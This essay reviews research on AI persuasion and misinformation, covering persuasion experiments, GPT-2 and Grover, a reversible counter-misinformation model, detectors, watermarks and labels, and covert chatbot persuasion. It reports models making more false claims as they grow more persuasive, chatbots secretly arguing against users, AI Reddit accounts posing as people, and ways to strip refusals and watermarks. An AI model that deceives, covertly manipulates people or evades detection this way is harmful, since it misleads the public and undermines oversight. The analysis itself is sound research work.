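Selection increased the persuasive effect of the Llama models by 2.3 percentage points, from 7.3, while the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, became roughly as persuasive as the far larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On commercial models, selection added only 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' candidate replies were more alike, which left less to choose between.

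Instructions had a similar effect. The most persuasive of the eight strategies the researchers tested was to supply as many facts and as much evidence as possible, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories and appealing to people's moral values did worse. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

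The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinions would move by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 in the experiment. The model would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%. A reader would therefore see about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation.

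### Whether the false claims do any of the work

These results could mean that false claims persuade people, or that a model pushed to be more persuasive makes more claims of every kind and gets more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation. In one test, they told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a change within the range of chance. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

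The fabrication test is weaker evidence than it sounds. The model seems to have largely ignored the instruction to make things up, since inaccuracy rose by only 2.5 points, far less than such an instruction should have produced. Even if false claims were highly persuasive, such a small increase would hardly have changed anyone's opinion. The analysis across all conditions is better evidence, though it shows only a correlation.

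In the same study, the researchers also trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made the models' claims 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same. Accuracy and persuasiveness can therefore change independently, so a developer may be able to improve one without losing the other.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain the gain in persuasion either. On average, each extra claim was associated with a 0.3-point rise in persuasion. Best-of-k selection added only about 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The rate comes from comparing different instructions, so it may not apply exactly to selection. But the reward model was probably also selecting for something else, such as how relevant the facts were or how clearly a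 reply stated them.

If inaccuracy is a by-product, the likely cause is that models can reliably recall only a limited number of facts about any one subject. A model that has to produce 25 claims about rent control instead of five will run out of those facts and start to produce plausible claims that may be false. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination predicts such errors for obscure facts. If accurate claims persuade as well as inaccurate ones, an honest advocate would lose little persuasive power by checking each claim first and dropping those that fail.

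### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a choice that people care about more, which candidate to vote for. A chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that 2,306 Americans took part and that the researchers had told the model to be respectful and fact-based.

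*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That is about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in earlier American elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots shifted candidate ratings by around ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already seen so much about Trump and Harris by late 2024 that a chatbot had little to add.

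The researchers had asked for facts, but the models' accuracy depended on which candidate they supported. According to the reviewers' reports published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the pro-Trump chatbot made less accurate claims than the pro-Harris one. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in models' knowledge and so spread more falsehoods for one side than for the other. An instruction to be truthful doesn't prevent this, because the model may treat its mistakes as facts.

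According to Fabio Giglietto's notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, less accurate arguments were no more persuasive, which agrees with the British results. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the experiment doesn't show how much a chatbot could persuade people who weren't expecting it.

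### AI against expert persuaders

If people respond to the number of claims, a fast writer should be more persuasive than a skilled one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the strongest models of the time competed against members of the public, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters picked the policy issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000.

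The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more. The AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. Later, 43 of the debaters came back, practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to about their length and speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost at once. The limits reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the limited AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They found it only a little less understanding, which suggests that the AI's advantage had not come from warmth.

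The AI was better at raising money too. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who talked about something unrelated, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

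Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the conversations about the charity, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

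The study also gives the most direct evidence on whether people notice false claims, and apparently they mostly don't. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If only accurate claims had persuaded people, including the inaccurate ones should have made the prediction worse.

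These are still correlations between averages, since nobody assigned persuaders to be more or less accurate. A persuader who makes many false claims may also write more clearly or choose better topics. A firmer answer would need an experiment that keeps the number of claims the same and randomly varies how many are false.

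## The argument that a good corrector is also a good deceiver

If readers rarely notice false claims, a model that can talk people out of a mistake may be able to talk them into one just as easily. This worry predates ChatGPT. Costello and colleagues describe the power to persuade as "fundamentally dual-use", meaning that it serves harmful ends as readily as good ones.

### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the staged release that followed. OpenAI published the 124-million-parameter version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, and studied the risks between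 releases.

Researchers at Cornell University had three versions of GPT-2 continue a New York Times article, and picked the few most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers found the continuations credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter version and about 75% of the time for the two larger versions, similar to the rate for real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head to head with the New York Times* also reports that readers can spot factual and grammatical errors in a story and still believe it.

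OpenAI also searched public forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. It found some talk of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, and almost no evidence of actual misuse. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) doubts that this monitoring was reliable, because it could not detect private plans or well-resourced groups such as those working for states. Solaiman and colleagues themselves say that such groups are hard to observe and the most likely to have the means to misuse the model.

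In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline, outlet and date. They had it rewrite articles from propaganda sites. Raters gave the originals an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's versions 2.42. The raters judged whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the scores reflect the articles' style more than whether raters believed them.

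OpenAI had at first withheld its model because of the danger. Zellers and colleagues argued for release and gave Grover to other researchers. They pointed out that Grover was the best available detector of its own articles, and that secrecy would not stop a determined propagandist, who could collect the data and train a similar model for about $35,000.

Text can be credible without changing anyone's mind. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that readers mostly could not tell AI-written stories from human ones, but that the AI-written stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. Later models seem to have been more persuasive, at least compared with existing propaganda. Michigan Public (2023) describes an experiment in which stories by a predecessor of ChatGPT swayed American readers almost as much as real Russian and Iranian propaganda.

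### A program that writes corrections

Other researchers used the same technology against falsehoods. He, Ahamad and Kumar (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Counter-Misinformation Response Generation*, cite research showing that ordinary users write 96% of the replies that dispute misinformation on Twitter. These replies are often poor. Of 754 that He and colleagues collected, all disputing false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, 38% were rude and 76% gave no evidence. The researchers had 17 students write 591 better ones, and used both sets to train a model based on GPT-2. They then improved it by reinforcement learning with the reward

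reward = α × politeness + β × refutation + γ × evidence + θ × fluency + λ × relevance

where the Greek letters set the importance of each quality.

This formula doesn't measure whether a reply is true. The refutation score estimates whether the reply rejects the post. The evidence score comes from a classifier that was trained on 573 replies with evidence and 573 without, so it recognises what a supported reply looks like but does not check the support. In one example, the model answered a claim that the vaccine is gene therapy by writing that it "only uses mRNA for immunization goal", which sounds like evidence but explains very little.

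Suppose someone gives the program a true post, such as "The vaccine does not contain a microchip". The same formula would reward a polite, fluent and relevant reply that rejects the post and offers something resembling evidence. The existing model might write such replies badly, since it was trained on only four vaccine myths, but its user could retrain it on replies that reject true posts. Bing He and colleagues discuss several limitations, including the risk of starting online arguments, but not this one.

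In a small human evaluation, two people compared each generated reply with a real one. In the 46 cases where they agreed, they preferred the generated reply 76% of the time. The study did not measure whether the replies changed what readers believed.

### The argument in premises

The worry about programs like this one rests on four premises:

1. The skills that make a correction convincing do not depend on its truth.
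2. Whoever runs the model chooses the conclusion it argues for.
3. Readers cannot check the text in time.
4. The text reaches many people.

The conclusion is that better correctors raise the risk of mass deception.

The argument also assumes, though people seldom say so, that deceivers don't already have an equally good tool. This was plausible in 2019, when few programs could write a coherent article, but it is much less so now that general-purpose assistants can argue for almost anything. A new program for correcting vaccine myths gives a propagandist little that an ordinary chatbot lacks. If the argument holds today, it is mainly an argument against persuasive models in general.

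### Do the skills depend on truth?

Control over a model's tone is easy to reverse. DExperts made insults less likely by multiplying each token's probability by a ratio. Dividing by the same ratio instead steers the earlier example, "Our new neighbours are", towards abuse:

| Token | Unsteered | Steered away from abuse | Steered towards abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| loud | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
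| idiots | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

Reversing the corrector requires only a change of sign, with no new data or training. The reversal moves the model further from its original behaviour than the correction does, with a KL divergence of 1.00 nats compared with 0.18, because it makes an uncommon word the usual one. This larger shift offers little protection, since text that a model seldom writes can still be fluent.

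Someone can use a corrector to deceive without reversing it. They would change the post that He and colleagues' program replies to, or a line in a chatbot's prompt. When Costello and colleagues changed a line in GPT-4o's prompt, it promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them.

However, some of a corrector's abilities depend on truth. A good corrector may look up sources, check its claims and drop those that fail. A deceiver would do better to turn this check off than to reverse it, because reversing it would select claims that are false but not necessarily convincing. An honest corrector loses little by keeping the check on. When GPT-4o was told to be accurate, it became far worse at promoting conspiracy theories but only slightly worse at debunking them.

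The first premise therefore holds for clear, courteous and detailed writing, but it is largely wrong about a corrector with a truth check that the user cannot remove. Such a corrector could still mislead people by choosing which facts to include.

### Who chooses the conclusion

The researchers whose models beat champion debaters say the question is now "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). A company that offers its model only as an online service can partly control this. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused to promote most conspiracy theories or argued against them, so users cannot always choose which conclusion the model argues for.

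But a user whose request is refused by one company's model can try another's. Claude, Gemini and Grok usually complied in the same experiment, and a less persuasive model may still be persuasive enough for the user's purpose. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

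Refusal, like an instruction to be accurate, works best against claims that the model can already identify as false. A model also cannot refuse every request for a one-sided argument, because lawyers, students and campaigners have good reasons to ask for one.

For models with downloadable weights, the second premise is close to true. The user can delete an instruction to be accurate, leave out the filters and weaken trained refusals with a little further training. Even GPT-2 was easy to redirect. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of it on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies quickly picked up the ideology and wrote consistent text.

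The history of GPT-2 also suggests that withholding a model gives others time to prepare but does not keep the technology from anyone for long. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 within months, and one group published its version. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer workable because motivated people could reproduce the results.

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor how people use the model or close accounts. The decision to publish matters most when the model is much better than those already available, because otherwise a deceiver can use one of those instead.

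### Detectors, watermarks and labels

Readers might be able to defend themselves if they knew that a program had written the text. Zellers and colleagues released Grover with this in mind. It distinguished its own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detector. The detectors had all been trained on thousands of Grover's articles. Accuracy was above 98% when the detector was larger than the generator and below 81% when it was smaller, so releasing a model helps defenders less if propagandists have a bigger one.

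OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full GPT-2 about 95% of the time, which is not accurate enough for judging single posts. If one post in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector also classified 95% of human posts correctly, only 16% of the posts it flagged would be from GPT-2. A propagandist can also make detection harder by retraining the generator. After OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%.

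Detectors may work better on whole accounts than on single posts. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover recognised only a small percentage of the text from their retrained models, but almost never flagged human writing. If a detector recognises 2% of machine-written posts and its successes are independent, it has a 98% chance of catching at least one of an account's 200 posts. But false alarms also accumulate. If the detector wrongly flags one human post in 1,000, about 18% of human users with 200 posts would get at least one flag, so a platform should look for several flags or other evidence. Solaiman and colleagues recommend metadata, such as how quickly an account writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

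A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds to a model's text. In one common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 from the favoured halves. A text with 130 would arise by chance only about once in 90,000 cases, so anyone with the key can be fairly sure that the model wrote it. Google has used a related method in Gemini. But this kind of watermark is added during decoding, so people who run a downloaded model can leave it out. Someone can also remove it by having another model paraphrase the text.

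Laws increasingly require such measures, but they leave large gaps for text, and a foreign propagandist with a downloaded model can ignore them. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to put machine-detectable marks on AI-generated text and to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text about matters of public interest must disclose it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, though the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems longer to add the marks. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and sound but not text, while an older state law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people in order to influence their vote.

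Accurately labeling text as AI-written may not make readers more careful. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people apparently saw no point in arguing with a program whose position they considered fixed. They may resist more on questions they care about, but this result is a good reason to test labels before relying on them.

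Labeling a text as AI-written also doesn't show whether it is true. Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely mainly on statistical features of the writing, not on evidence for its claims. A perfect detector would flag both an AI-written correction and an AI-written lie, and would miss a lie written by a person. Teaching people about AI may help more, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson gives some protection.

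The third premise holds up fairly well for a single conversation. It applies less in the longer run, because a later correction can undo much of the harm if it reaches the person who needs it.

### Getting people to listen

The fourth premise has the least support. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. In most experiments, researchers get that attention by paying people to take part.

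*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that campaigning by chatbot costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate, which Simon cites, includes the cost of reaching voters as well as convincing them. At these rates, a campaign with a million dollars would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people with chatbots and 10,000 with traditional methods. The saving is useful but limited, because a campaign still has to pay to reach voters even when the arguments are almost free.

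In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds almost no effects of AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that tried AI for text messages. Tadepalli cites one campaign that got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it contacted, and only 10–20% of those who replied kept talking to the chatbot for an hour or more.

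The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect an election and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. An AI-generated advertisement is also very different from a conversation. The response rate is more informative because it measures whether people respond at all, a step that experiments skip.

Known influence operations have fared no better. In 2024 OpenAI published its first report on groups that had secretly used its models for propaganda. According to Tadepalli, it covered five operations and rated how far each one's content had spread on a six-point scale. None scored above 2, meaning that none had reached a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. More recently, an investigation found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China.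 Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but that is a guess.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion more directly, in a field experiment that gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

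Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate. Their covert chatbot could argue only when the right subject came up, so many users may have met few of its arguments. This is a realistic test of a general-purpose assistant that someone has secretly biased, but a weaker test of a chatbot that keeps steering the conversation towards politics or distorts several subjects at once.

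### Who already has an audience

The best reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that some people already have an audience. Millions of people bring their questions to chatbots, so a company that runs one, or a government that controls the company, does not need to win attention.

As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 1.7% reply. Even if all 1,700 had a conversation as effective as the open one in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, only about 360 would change their answer. A chatbot that 100,000 people already used could covertly change about 1,000 answers, despite being far less persuasive per person. To match that, the campaign would need conversations with nearly 5% of its list. The two cases involve different political questions, so the exact numbers mean little, but control over a popular service can clearly matter more than skill in argument.

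There is also some evidence that AI-written text persuades people outside the laboratory. Gülen (2025) reports in *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* that researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The comments changed people's minds more often than human ones did. The researchers stopped after an outcry over ethics, and *How Far Did They Go?* analyses the comments that the forum's moderators later published, including how the AI accounts took on identities and claimed authority. These readers were not paid to take part, but users of this forum post their opinions so that others will challenge them, which makes them an unusually willing audience.

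The lack of known successes is also less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches on its own service. Its reports would not include an operation that used a downloaded model or that nobody noticed. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals in the world, but says this is surprisingly difficult to know. Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as parts of persuasion. If models improve at those, the bottleneck will offer less protection.

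Once people are listening, an AI can change their behaviour as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) finds sizeable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. This matters most for small-scale deception. A fraudster needs only a few victims who keep talking, so a response rate too low for a political campaign may be enough for fraud.

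### Corrections have to find readers too

People who correct falsehoods also have to win attention, and they have to check their facts as well. Wolfe and Mitra (2024), in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*, interviewed 38 people at 29 fact-checking organisations. Several used ChatGPT to polish or restructure their reports, which people then reviewed. One hoped a model could eventually write first drafts. If AI makes the writing nearly instant but the checking still takes hours, a fact-checker gains less speed than a propagandist who checks nothing.

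Corrections can gain an advantage from where they appear. The social network X shows Community Notes, short corrections written by users, directly below the posts they concern, so they reach the same audience. In July 2025 X began a trial that lets AI programs write these notes. A note still appears only if human users who have tended to disagree with each other in the past rate it well.

This arrangement limits both the second premise and the fourth. The program's owner can choose what a note argues, but cannot make X display it. The protection depends on whether raters can recognise a misleading note. Suppose that AI programs submit 1,000 notes, of which 100 are misleading, and that raters approve 30% of the accurate notes and 10% of the misleading ones. About 3.6% of the displayed notes are then misleading. If the programs learn to make misleading notes look as helpful as accurate ones,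 the share rises to 10%, the same as among the submitted notes.

Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest this could happen by accident. Models that learned from human approval got better at convincing people without getting better at the task. A developer who trained a note-writing program only on ratings would run the same risk. Checking the sources first and using the ratings as a second test would be safer.

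### Equally able, but not equally harmful

Two models that are equally able to persuade a willing listener can do very different amounts of harm, because harm also depends on who uses the model, how many people pay attention, what they do as a result and whether a correction reaches them. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that several models, when free to lie, were about as good at promoting the theories as at debunking them. But the consequences differed, since debunking had much more effect on what people would post, and a quick correction undid most of the damage from promotion.

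Some of the differences favour the deceiver, who can skip fact-checking, pick the most receptive audience and invent a new story when the old one fails. A corrector usually has to reach people who have already heard the falsehood. So the effects of a corrector and a deceiver might not cancel out, even if the two had equal skill and the same budget.

The original conclusion that better correctors raise the risk of mass deception is too strong. A corrector adds little to that risk if it checks its claims and its users cannot turn the check off. A corrector that anyone can redirect also adds little if equally persuasive models are already available. Someone using even a very persuasive model would still have to find an audience.

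A narrower version of the argument still holds. If a developer makes a model more persuasive without adding a check that what it writes is true, whoever controls the model can use most of the improvement to spread falsehoods among people who are already listening. This applies most clearly to models with downloadable weights and to the owners of services that people consult every day. Developers therefore have a reason to build and test the check together with the persuasive skill, and to assess before releasing a model how much it adds to what deceivers can already get.
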